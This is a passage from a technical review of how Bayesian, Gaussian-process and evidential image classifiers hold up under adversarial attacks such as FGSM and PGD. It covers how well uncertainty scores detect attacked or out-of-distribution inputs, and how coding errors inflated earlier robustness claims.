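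The first property is that the model's predictions do not change under any transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as a small shift of the image. The second is that epistemic uncertainty rises quickly enough away from the training data. In the proof for two classes, a prediction is confident if it gives one class a probability above 0.9. The idealised model labels every training point correctly with probability 1. Its output is continuous, so each training point is surrounded by a small ball in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the second property requires the mutual information to exceed 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 0.9/0.1 prediction. Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so it also exceeds 0.325 nats, and neither class can have a probability above 0.9. Every input therefore gets either a confident correct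 answer or an unconfident one.

The argument depends mostly on the second property, which assumes that uncertainty is high everywhere an attacker would want it to be low. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove such a model exists, and that some architectures raise their uncertainty too slowly. The first property keeps the model useful. A nearest-neighbour classifier that answers only when an input is very close to a training image would also be safe, but it would reject most legitimate inputs. If the data lie on two concentric spheres, a model that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to cover both, but for photographs, nobody can list all the transformations the model should ignore.

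To test the second property, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they could calculate. They compressed images of handwritten 0s, 1s and 4s to two numbers each, defined a known density over those numbers, and generated 5,000 training images from it. An image's density fell as an attack progressed, and the mutual information of an HMC network correlated strongly with low density. So with near-perfect inference, uncertainty measured distance from the data.

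They also attacked the HMC network with the momentum iterative method, which is related to PGD but accumulates the gradient across steps. The table compares the HMC network with an ordinary one, using random noise of the same size as a control.

| Network | $L_\infty$ budget | Attack changes the label | Noise changes the label | Mean entropy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
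| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At the larger budget, the ordinary network was almost always wrong and almost always certain. Against the HMC network, the attack did little better than noise, and the entropy rose. This matches the theory, but Gal and Smith computed each gradient from a single network drawn from the posterior. Although momentum smooths out some of the randomness, a weak attack may still partly explain the result.

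Dropout performed worse. With a perturbation limit of 0.175, the same method changed the label on 91% of MNIST images for one dropout network and 79% for an ensemble of four. Gal and Smith also used the "holes" in dropout's uncertainty to build an attack. The model confidently labelled 76% of the nonsense images they generated from these holes, although the sample contained only 15 images. Finding the holes required only the model's uncertainty scores, not its gradients.

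### Gradients that cancel out

A second theoretical argument concerns the attacker's gradient. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) considers a very large network trained to convergence on unlimited data. It proves that the gradient of the network's loss, averaged over the posterior, is zero at almost every point on the data manifold.

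Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane. A fully trained network has the lowest possible loss everywhere on the line, so moving along the line does not change the loss, and any remaining gradient must point straight up or straight down. The data do not determine which, because for every network whose gradient points up at some location, there is another that makes the same predictions on the line but whose gradient points down. If the prior favours neither network, they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel in the posterior average. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, even though either network would be easy to attack by itself.

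The cancellation depends on how the networks differ. The bootstrap trains each network on a random resample of the data. Carbone and colleagues expect it to give no protection, because it makes the networks vary along the manifold rather than perpendicular to it.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently large network and exact samples from the posterior, and Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to these conditions. It also covers only gradients at points on the manifold, but an attacker can start PGD from a random point within the budget, which usually lies off the manifold. More fundamentally, a zero gradient makes a harmful change harder to find but does not rule one out.

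In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they added samples, levelling off at about 100 samples. They then compared FGSM and PGD with a random attack that moves every pixel up or down by the full budget of 0.1. The table gives accuracy on 500 attacked images.

| Dataset and inference method | Random attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
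| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Carbone and colleagues thought the weakness of FGSM and PGD confirmed the theorem. But the random changes lay within the same budget, so a capable attacker could have used them. On MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy against the best possible attack was therefore at most 85.0%, not 97.0%. When following the gradient does less damage than random noise, the gradient calculation has failed, either because the gradient really vanishes or because the code contains an error.

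The same experiments covered more than 1,000 networks. Among the HMC networks, the more accurate ones were also more robust to FGSM, whereas more accurate ordinary networks are usually less robust. Variational networks did not consistently show this reversal.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the theorem and reports that Bayesian networks also resist gradient-free attacks better than ordinary networks do. If correct, this result would answer the objection that a vanishing gradient merely hides the harmful changes.

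### Early evidence from uncertainty scores

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) accepted that attacks would succeed and asked whether the uncertainty score would reveal them. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, they trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM. One kind used Monte Carlo dropout, and the other three represented the distribution over weights in different ways.

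Rawat and colleagues recorded predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that disagree with the most common prediction. If 15 of 20 samples predict a 7, the variation ratio is 0.25. Accuracy fell quickly as the attack grew stronger, but all three measures rose well above their values on clean images. Adding random noise raised them in much the same way, so it would be hard to distinguish an attack from a noisy photograph using these scores.

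Rawat and colleagues tested only a one-step attack. Smith and Gal also tried multi-step attacks, using their photographs of cats and dogs and a large pre-trained network with dropout before the final layer. The table gives AUROC at the smaller of their two budgets.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method (one step) | 56% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
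| BIM | 90% | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Momentum iterative method | 92% | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Only mutual information beat chance, and it did best against the attacks that succeeded most often. Smith and Gal suspected that the poor result for the one-step attack was related to its low success rate. They did not consider dropout a convincing defence by itself, because attacks could still succeed with changes too small to see, but they took the results as evidence that better uncertainty estimates would make networks more robust. In their other 2018 paper, an ensemble of five dropout networks raised the AUROC of mutual information on the same dataset from 0.63 to 0.77.

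### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and the correlation usually falls as the inputs move apart. A Bayesian neural network with a single hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide, so it makes sense to look for the behaviour that both theorems describe in Gaussian processes.

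Their uncertainty can be written down exactly in simple cases. Take a regression problem with one noise-free training point, a prior variance of 1 and the common squared exponential kernel with length scale $\lambda$. At distance $d$ from the training point, the variance is

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

At two length scales the variance is 0.98, nearly its maximum, but at a tenth of a length scale it is only 0.01. Whether the variance reveals an attack therefore depends on the length scale $\lambda$. A short length scale gives small changes a high variance, but it also makes the model uncertain about every new handwritten digit. If the length scale is long enough to connect different people's handwriting, a small adversarial change barely raises the variance. Gal and Smith note more generally that a Gaussian process can fail their second condition if uncertainty grows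 too slowly under its kernel.

Pixel distance is a poor basis for classifying images, so a common remedy is to let a neural network extract features and put a Gaussian process on top, as Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani did in 2017. But the attacker can then target the network. A small change to the pixels can move the features a long way, perhaps into a region full of training examples from the wrong class, where the Gaussian process is likely to predict that class with low uncertainty. Density estimates on hidden-layer activations have the same weakness. Classification with a Gaussian process also requires approximate inference, which is not guaranteed to match the exact posterior.

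Grosse and colleagues attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier in *The limitations of model uncertainty in adversarial settings* (2018). Feng and colleagues credit them with first showing that an attacker can defeat Bayesian detection of adversarial examples. The question remained open for Bayesian neural networks, and other papers continued to cite their reported robustness as a known fact.

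### Errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues read the public code behind four papers that claimed robustness for Bayesian neural networks: the two on vanishing gradients, Smith and Gal's detection study, and a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues that added a regularisation term to training. All four codebases contained errors that weakened the attacks, and none of the claims held up after Feng and colleagues corrected the errors.

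One mistake was to average the gradients instead of taking the gradient of the average. Let $p_i$ be the probability that sampled network $i$ gives the correct class. The attacker wants to lower the average $\bar p$. Rawat and colleagues had already worked out the gradient of the corresponding loss:

$$\nabla_x L(\bar p) = \frac{\sum_i p_i \, \nabla_x L(p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss gives the most weight to the networks that still favour the correct class. A plain average of the networks' loss gradients weights them all equally, so the attack can keep increasing the loss of networks that are already wrong. Suppose three networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Pushing the last one down to 0.0001 raises the average loss by about 1.5, but it lowers the average probability only from 0.603 to 0.600, and the prediction stays correct.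 In the infinite-data limit, all the networks agree on the data, so the weights are equal and the two gradients coincide, but in a real network they can differ considerably.

All four papers' code also applied the softmax function twice. Standard attack software is designed to take a network's raw outputs and convert them to probabilities itself. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so its outputs have already been through a softmax. Applying it again brings the probabilities closer together. With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class a probability of 1 becomes 0.23 for that class and about 0.085 for each of the others. The attacker then follows the gradient of a much less confident prediction than the model's own.

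In the two vanishing-gradient papers, the raw outputs were also so large that the calculation overflowed, and the computed gradient was exactly zero for many images. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves such an image unchanged. Feng and colleagues divided the raw outputs by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the attacked images on the original network.

Zhang and colleagues' code computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network. Its PGD step size was also many thousands of times larger than the budget, so every step moved the pixels to the edge of the permitted range and the attack could not make fine adjustments. The table shows accuracy on attacked MNIST images before and after the corrections.

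| Model | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (Carbone and colleagues) | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational (Carbone and colleagues) | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues ran the original code for Zhang and colleagues' regularised network and obtained an accuracy of 11.4% under PGD at a budget of 0.16. Correcting the code reduced this to 4.2%.

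The 97.0% and 2.19% figures are not directly comparable because Carbone and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, whereas Feng and colleagues describe a budget of 0.3 for the re-test. Some of the drop may therefore come from the larger budget. But Feng and colleagues also tried a range of smaller budgets on their own networks and still found no support for the original claim that Bayesian networks are especially robust. The results varied with the random seed and training settings, but Bayesian networks showed no marked advantage over ordinary ones. According to their survey, Blaas also found no difference between HMC and an ordinary network in 2021.

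Feng and colleagues accept the theorem about vanishing gradients in the infinite-data limit but dispute the experiments, and they see no evidence that the theorem explains how real networks behave. Their corrected PGD results also undercut the claim about gradient-free attacks, because a model that PGD can fool almost every time is not robust at that budget, even if another attack performs poorly against it.

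The code for Smith and Gal's detector had two further problems. It left the network's batch normalisation layers in training mode, and it ran clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. Batch normalisation layers rescale activations using an average and a spread, which come from the current batch during training but should be fixed at test time. Each image's score could therefore depend on which group it belonged to, information that a deployed detector would not have.

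The other problem affected the noisy images, which Smith and Gal had included to make the test harder. Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code cut them off at 1 after adding the noise. Nearly every pixel became 0 or 1, and the noisy images all looked much alike. The network had very low epistemic uncertainty about them, so they were easy to separate from the attacked images and raised the AUROC.

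After the corrections, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the system rejected more inputs, so rejecting on uncertainty was no better than rejecting at random. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues did not recompute the AUROC, which was originally 0.73. They also built a stronger attack, which first fools the network with dropout switched off and then spends 40 steps lowering the uncertainty of the dropout version. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector. The ensemble experiment in Gal and Smith's other paper used the same set-up, but Feng and colleagues did not re-test it.

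Simple checks would have exposed most of these mistakes. Feng and colleagues recommend checking for zero gradients during the attack and raising the budget to see whether the model eventually breaks. If it still looks robust, they recommend attacking a single network with weights drawn from the posterior. Outside the four papers, the double softmax and the averaged gradients also appear in code by Wicker and colleagues (2021), where they produced a robust accuracy of 40% for HMC on Fashion-MNIST. A correct attack would reduce this to about 6%.

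### Detection under a correct attack

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two forms of variational inference. Parameter-space variational inference fits a Gaussian to each weight. Function-space variational inference, which was the state of the art for uncertainty estimates, works with the functions the weights produce. The $L_\infty$ budgets were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

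PGD reduced the accuracy of every network to very low levels. On MNIST, the accuracy of a small convolutional network fell to 0.57% under HMC and 1.10% under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of all the networks, Bayesian or not, fell to between about 4% and 5%.

The test set for detection was half clean and half attacked. The system rejected the inputs with the highest predictive entropy. Its score, average selective accuracy, is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Suppose the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, so its accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, which raises accuracy to 100% once half the inputs are rejected, while the worst detector rejects all the clean images first, which lowers accuracy to zero at the same point. Rejecting at random keeps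 accuracy at 50%.

Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the best possible score and 12.5% as the worst. These figures assume that accuracy changes linearly until half the inputs have been rejected, but the exact limits are a little narrower. After the worst possible detector has rejected a share $r$ of all inputs, the accuracy on the rest is $(0.5 - r)/(1 - r)$. At $r = 0.25$ this is 33%, compared with 25% under the linear assumption. Averaging the exact values gives a worst score of about 15.3% and a best score of about 84.7%, so a detector that scores 15% is doing as badly as possible.

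The strongest attack, PGD+, takes 40 steps to fool the classifier, then another 40 to lower the predictive entropy, while staying within the perturbation budget around the original image. Feng and colleagues found this more effective than 80 steps on a weighted sum of the two objectives. The table gives average selective accuracy in per cent.

| Inference method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
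|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Parameter-space variational | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Function-space variational | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

The FGSM column helps explain the early optimism. Under that attack, uncertainty is at least as high as on clean images, so rejecting uncertain inputs improves accuracy, much as Rawat and colleagues' results suggested. Two of the scores exceed the ceiling because the classifier still recognised some of the attacked images.

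Under ordinary PGD, the three approximate methods scored well below 50. They rejected clean images and kept attacked ones, even though the attacker targeted only the classifier, not the detector. PGD+ generally made their performance even worse.

HMC on MNIST was the exception. Even under PGD+ it scored 60.2, so its uncertainty still gave some information about which images were under attack. This fits Gal and Smith's view that poor inference, rather than the Bayesian approach itself, makes these networks vulnerable. But the advantage was modest, and on Fashion-MNIST HMC scored 41.3, worse than random rejection. Its accuracy without rejection had also collapsed on both datasets. Feng and colleagues used ten posterior samples for each step of the attack and saw no need for more, but a longer attack or one with more samples might have lowered HMC's score further.

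### Detecting shifted inputs

Bayesian networks are also popular for out-of-distribution detection, and Feng and colleagues were the first to attack them in that role. They mixed equal numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and altered only the out-of-distribution ones to lower their predictive entropy. These images came from Fashion-MNIST for the MNIST networks, from MNIST for the Fashion-MNIST networks and from SVHN for the CIFAR-10 networks. Any answer to an out-of-distribution image counts as wrong, so the score has the same limits as before.

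| Inference method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 | 47.2 | 77.6 | 45.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 20.0 | 77.1 | 21.4 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| Parameter-space variational | 83.9 | 18.0 | 75.3 | 16.8 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| Function-space variational | 84.1 | 15.5 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

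Without an attack, detection on MNIST was almost perfect. Under PGD, every approximate method on CIFAR-10 fell to the minimum score, which means that the system rejected nearly all the genuine CIFAR-10 photographs before the altered house numbers. This included function-space variational inference, the best approximate method without an attack. HMC again did better than the approximations, but slightly worse than random rejection. FGSM did far less damage on CIFAR-10, where scores stayed between 73 and 78.

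HMC's partial resistance has little practical use at present because HMC does not scale to large networks. Feng and colleagues tested it on a network with about 100,000 parameters and left open whether a larger one would do better. They also excluded LiBRe, a Bayesian add-on for detecting attacks that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2021, because it departs from standard Bayesian inference. Their results therefore do not show whether LiBRe would withstand an attack aimed at its uncertainty score.

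## Networks that output a distribution over class probabilities

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout and ensembles all estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks. An evidential network needs only one forward pass. It outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over vectors of class probabilities, instead of the single vector a softmax gives. This takes less computation, but it makes the uncertainty score a deterministic function of the input, so an attacker can follow its gradient without averaging over random samples.

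### From evidence to an uncertainty score

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, based their score on the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which allows a system to leave some of its belief unassigned. For $K$ classes, the network outputs $K$ non-negative numbers $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the evidence for each class. The other quantities follow from these:

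$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the Dirichlet parameters and $S$ is the distribution's strength. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\hat p_k$, the mean of the Dirichlet for that class. The belief in class $k$ is $e_k/S$, and the beliefs and $u$ add up to 1. With no evidence, $S = K$, $u = 1$ and the Dirichlet is flat, so every vector of class probabilities is equally plausible.

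The table compares three outputs for a problem with three classes. Entropy and mutual information are in nats.

| Dirichlet parameters | Strength $S$ | Uncertainty $u$ | Probability of the top class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1) | 12 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.566 | 0.070 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.040 | 0.206 |
| (20, 10, 10) | 40 | 0.075 | 0.50 | 1.040 | 0.025 |

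The first network has nine units of evidence for one class, and the second has only one. The last two rows have identical class probabilities, so a softmax could not distinguish them. In the second row the network has little evidence for any class, whereas in the third it has plenty of evidence that the input is ambiguous. Both $u$ and the mutual information, which has a closed form for a Dirichlet, distinguish these cases.

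The score depends on the number of classes. Nine units of evidence give $u = 0.25$ with three classes but 0.53 with ten, so a threshold chosen for one task does not carry over to a task with a different number of classes. The score also does not depend on which class the evidence supports. An attack that turns (10, 1, 1) into (1, 10, 1) changes the label but leaves $u$ at 0.25. An attacker only has to increase the sum of the network's outputs to get an otherwise rejected input accepted.

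### How training sets the evidence

Nobody can label an image with the correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn it from ordinary class labels. With $y_k = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one image is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda_t\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\right]$$

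The first term is the squared error of the prediction and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as evidence grows. The last term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The parameters $\tilde\alpha$ are the network's own, except that the correct class's value is reset to 1, so this term penalises only evidence for wrong classes. Its weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could push the network towards giving no evidence for inputs it has not yet learned to classify.

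With the penalty on misleading evidence at full weight, the output (10, 1, 1) has a loss of about 0.06 if the first class is correct and about 3.85 if the second is correct. The penalty accounts for 2.29 of the larger loss. An output with no evidence has a loss of about 0.83 whichever class is correct. For a training image that the network cannot classify, giving no evidence therefore produces a much lower loss on average than a confident guess.

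The same penalty makes $u$ respond to ambiguity as well as to unfamiliarity. Suppose there are two classes and identical images carry each label half the time. Any evidence the network produces for one class is then misleading on half of the copies. The average loss is lowest when both parameters are about 1.12, which gives $u \approx 0.89$ however many copies the training set contains, whereas epistemic uncertainty should disappear with unlimited data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) lists such non-vanishing uncertainty among several theoretical limitations that earlier work had found in evidential methods. In attack detection, a threshold on $u$ can therefore reject a clean but ambiguous digit, as a threshold on predictive entropy does.

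A more serious gap is that the loss applies only to training images. No term in it requires low evidence on inputs unlike them, although an attack detector depends on that behaviour. Sensoy and colleagues found that evidential networks often behaved this way anyway. When one trained on MNIST digits was shown images of letters, its predictions had higher entropy than those of dropout, ensembles or variational Bayesian networks. The *Mirage* paper argues that faithful estimates need some account of uncertainty about the model itself, which evidential networks were designed to do without. It proposes training several networks on random resamples of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. That might improve detection of unfamiliar data, but Carbone and colleagues expected variation from resampling to give no protection against attacks.

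### The first test on attacked images

Sensoy and colleagues attacked their network with FGSM at a range of perturbation sizes, on MNIST and on a five-class subset of CIFAR-10. They compared it with an ordinary network, dropout and variational networks, but left out deep ensembles because their training already included adversarial examples. On clean images, the evidential network was about as accurate as the others. It reached 99.3% on MNIST and 83% on the CIFAR-10 subset, compared with 99.4% and 76% for the ordinary network.

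Under attack on MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy but made its wrong predictions with high confidence. The evidential network lost more accuracy, but its wrong predictions had close to the maximum entropy. Results on the CIFAR-10 subset were similar. Sensoy and colleagues concluded that their method withstood adversarial perturbations better than the previous state of the art.

One-step attacks are a poor basis for that conclusion. In Feng and colleagues' tests, several Bayesian networks also gave useful uncertainty estimates under FGSM, but not under PGD. The design of the evidential network may also have weakened the attack. Its output layer can use a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and has zero gradient there. On a clean digit, a well-trained network should have no evidence for the wrong classes, so the gradient of their outputs is zero. FGSM can then use the gradient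 to reduce evidence for the correct class, but not to increase evidence for a wrong one. Reducing evidence raises $u$, which is what the defender wants. Sensoy and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an attack that started from a random point, or that increased the values before the ReLU, could have tested it.

### Training a network to be uncertain under attack

Prior Networks also output a Dirichlet distribution, but their training data includes examples on which the network should be uncertain. The target is a sharp Dirichlet centred on the correct class for an ordinary image, and a flat one for an out-of-distribution image. This fills the gap in the evidential loss, at least for the kinds of unfamiliar input that the defender includes in training.

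Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, showed that the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose again that identical images carry each of two labels half the time, with target parameters (101, 1) for one label and (1, 101) for the other. Minimising the forward divergence favours a distribution that covers both targets. A single Dirichlet of the usual shape cannot peak at both ends, so the fit spreads out and looks like the response to an unfamiliar input. With the divergence reversed, the best output is the average of the target parameters, (51, 51). The two classes are equally probable, which expresses the ambiguity, but the strength is still 102 and $u$ is only 0.02, so the image can be distinguished from an unfamiliar one. The evidential loss gives the same image a $u$ of about 0.89.

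Malinin and Gales then added adversarial examples to the training data. The target for an attacked image was a wide Dirichlet that still favoured the correct class. The trained network tends to keep the right label under attack, and if the label does change, the low evidence should expose the attack. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), adaptive attacks needed more computation to change the prediction and evade detection than they did against dropout or ordinary adversarial training. These attacks were designed with the detector in mind, so the result is better evidence than most early detectors have. However, a determined attacker may be willing to use the extra computation.

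*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, 2026) combines evidential learning with adversarial training for selective prediction. It reports that this "evidential adversarial training" gives better trade-offs between robustness and uncertainty than earlier adversarial training methods, which are a harder baseline than an undefended evidential network. A better trade-off need not mean strong detection, however, because the network could still answer many attacked inputs incorrectly.

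### Attacks on Dirichlet-based models

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) made the first large study of how these models behave under attack, using both image and tabular data. They tested whether the uncertainty score still separates correct predictions from wrong ones when inputs are under attack, whether it can reveal which inputs have been altered, and whether it still separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution data when the attacker targets the score itself. They found that the estimates were not robust on any of the three tasks.

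In the third task, the attacker only has to move the score across the threshold and does not need to cause a wrong label. The tabular experiments also make it unlikely that the weakness is limited to images or convolutional networks. The models compute the score from the same kind of differentiable output for both image and tabular data.

Adversarial training made little difference in the study, but smoothing helped significantly. The defender adds random noise to several copies of the input, computes the uncertainty of each, and takes the median. If five copies score 0.10, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80, the median is 0.72 despite the one low score. An attacker therefore has to lower the score throughout a neighbourhood of the input instead of at a single point.

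How much smoothing helps should depend on the size of the noise relative to the attack. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, tested a smoothed evidential network with 50 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.01 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, smoothing cut the share of attacked inputs that the network answered from 20.0% to 3.3%, but on MNIST it cut the share only from 52.2% to 48.8%. If pixels run from 0 to 1, noise at this level has a typical $L_2$ length of 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than five times the attack's budget of 0.1. On the smaller MNIST images, its typical length is 0.28, well below the attack's budget of 1.0. Noise much smaller than the attack probably leaves most copies in the region the attack was designed to reach. More noise might help on MNIST, but it would also disturb the scores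 of clean digits.

### Discounting evidence when transformed views conflict

Barker and colleagues presented their own method, conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* at a 2026 machine-learning conference. C-EDL works with an evidential network that has already been trained. It makes $T = 5$ transformed views of the input, using rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to two pixels and slight noise. These changes should not alter what the image shows, so the network should produce similar evidence for every view, but the evidence may differ between views if the image has been attacked.

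Averaging the views can hide a conflict between them. Suppose that two views give the parameters (9, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 1). Each has $S = 11$ and $u = 0.27$. Their average, (5, 5, 1), has the same $S$ and $u$ even though the two views favour different classes, because $u$ depends only on the total evidence, which averaging leaves unchanged here. C-EDL therefore measures the conflict and reduces the evidence accordingly.

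It computes two kinds of conflict. The first is variability within a class across the views:

$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\alpha_k$ over the $T$ views. The second is contradiction between classes within each view:

$$q_{kj} = \frac{2\,m_{kj}^2}{M_{kj}\,S}, \qquad Q_t = \sum_{k<j} q_{kj}^2$$

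For each pair of classes in view $t$, $m_{kj}$ is the smaller of the two parameters, $M_{kj}$ is the larger and $S$ is the strength of that view. The value $q_{kj}$ is large when the two classes have nearly equal parameters that account for much of the total, and $Q_t$ adds up the squares over all pairs. $C_{\text{inter}}$ is the average of $1 - e^{-\beta Q_t}$ over the views. The method combines the two measures and discounts the averaged parameters $\bar\alpha_k$:

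$$C = 1 - (1 - C_{\text{intra}})(1 - C_{\text{inter}}) - \lambda(C_{\text{intra}} - C_{\text{inter}})^2, \qquad \tilde\alpha_k = \bar\alpha_k\, e^{-\delta C}$$

The default settings are $\beta = 1.5$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. The discount multiplies every class by the same factor, so it lowers the strength without changing the predicted label or the class probabilities obtained by averaging. The table applies the formulas to three pairs of views.

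| View 1 | View 2 | $u$ after averaging | Conflict $C$ | $u$ after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 1) | (9, 1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| (9, 1, 1) | (1, 9, 1) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| (9, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

When the views agree, the discount has almost no effect. When they contradict each other, $u$ rises from 0.27 to 0.42. Nearly all of the conflict in that row comes from $C_{\text{intra}}$, because each view is confident and $C_{\text{inter}}$ does not compare one view with another. In the last row, where the second view produces no evidence, averaging alone raises $u$ and the discount raises it further.

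The first row also applies to an attacked image if (9, 1, 1) is the wrong answer. Views that agree on a wrong answer produce hardly any discount, just as dropout passes that agree produce no variance.

The discount is limited, so an attacker can offset some conflict by building up more evidence. With $C$ between 0 and 1, as Barker and colleagues intend, the default settings can multiply $u$ by at most 2.7. An attack that builds up a strength of 300 over three classes has $u = 0.01$, and the largest discount raises that only to 0.027.

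The second detail is an error in the 2025 proof that $C$ never decreases as conflict increases. The proof assumes that the ratio $\sigma_k/\mu_k$ cannot exceed 1, but for five positive numbers it can approach 2. For example, the values 41, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 16, so the ratio is about 1.8. If $C_{\text{inter}}$ is close to zero, $C$ is roughly $C_{\text{intra}} - C_{\text{intra}}^2/2$, which peaks at $C_{\text{intra}} = 1$ and then falls. Extreme disagreement could therefore lead to a smaller discount than moderate disagreement. This is probably rare on ordinary inputs, because $C_{\text{intra}}$ averages over all classes and most classes receive little evidence in any view, but an attacker could look for such cases.

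### What C-EDL gained and what it cost

Barker and colleagues tested six pairs of datasets, training the network on the first and using the second as out-of-distribution data. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, EMNIST contains handwritten letters, and the last pair is photographs of flowers and photographs of weeds. The attack was PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 1.0 for networks trained on MNIST and 0.1 for the others. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that each system answered, averaged over ten runs, so lower is better. "Averaged views" means C-EDL without the discount.

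| Training data and out-of-distribution data | Evidential network | Smoothed | Averaged views | C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 52.2 | 48.8 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 20.9 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, EMNIST | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 20.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 14.0 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Oxford Flowers, Deep Weeds | 13.6 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

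C-EDL answered fewer attacked inputs than the plain evidential network on every dataset pair. The conference paper's summary lists a reduction of up to about 90%, close to the result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Most of the benefit came from the transformed views, not the conflict discount. On Fashion-MNIST, averaging cut the share from 52.2% to 16.4%, and the discount removed less than one more percentage point, well within the variation between runs. A rotation or shift therefore seems to mostly destroy the evidence that the attack created without producing confident evidence for another class, as in the last row of the earlier example. The discount mattered more on the flower photographs, where it cut the share from 6.9% to 1.9%.

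The next table shows what happened to inputs that nobody had attacked. A good system answers most clean inputs and few out-of-distribution ones.

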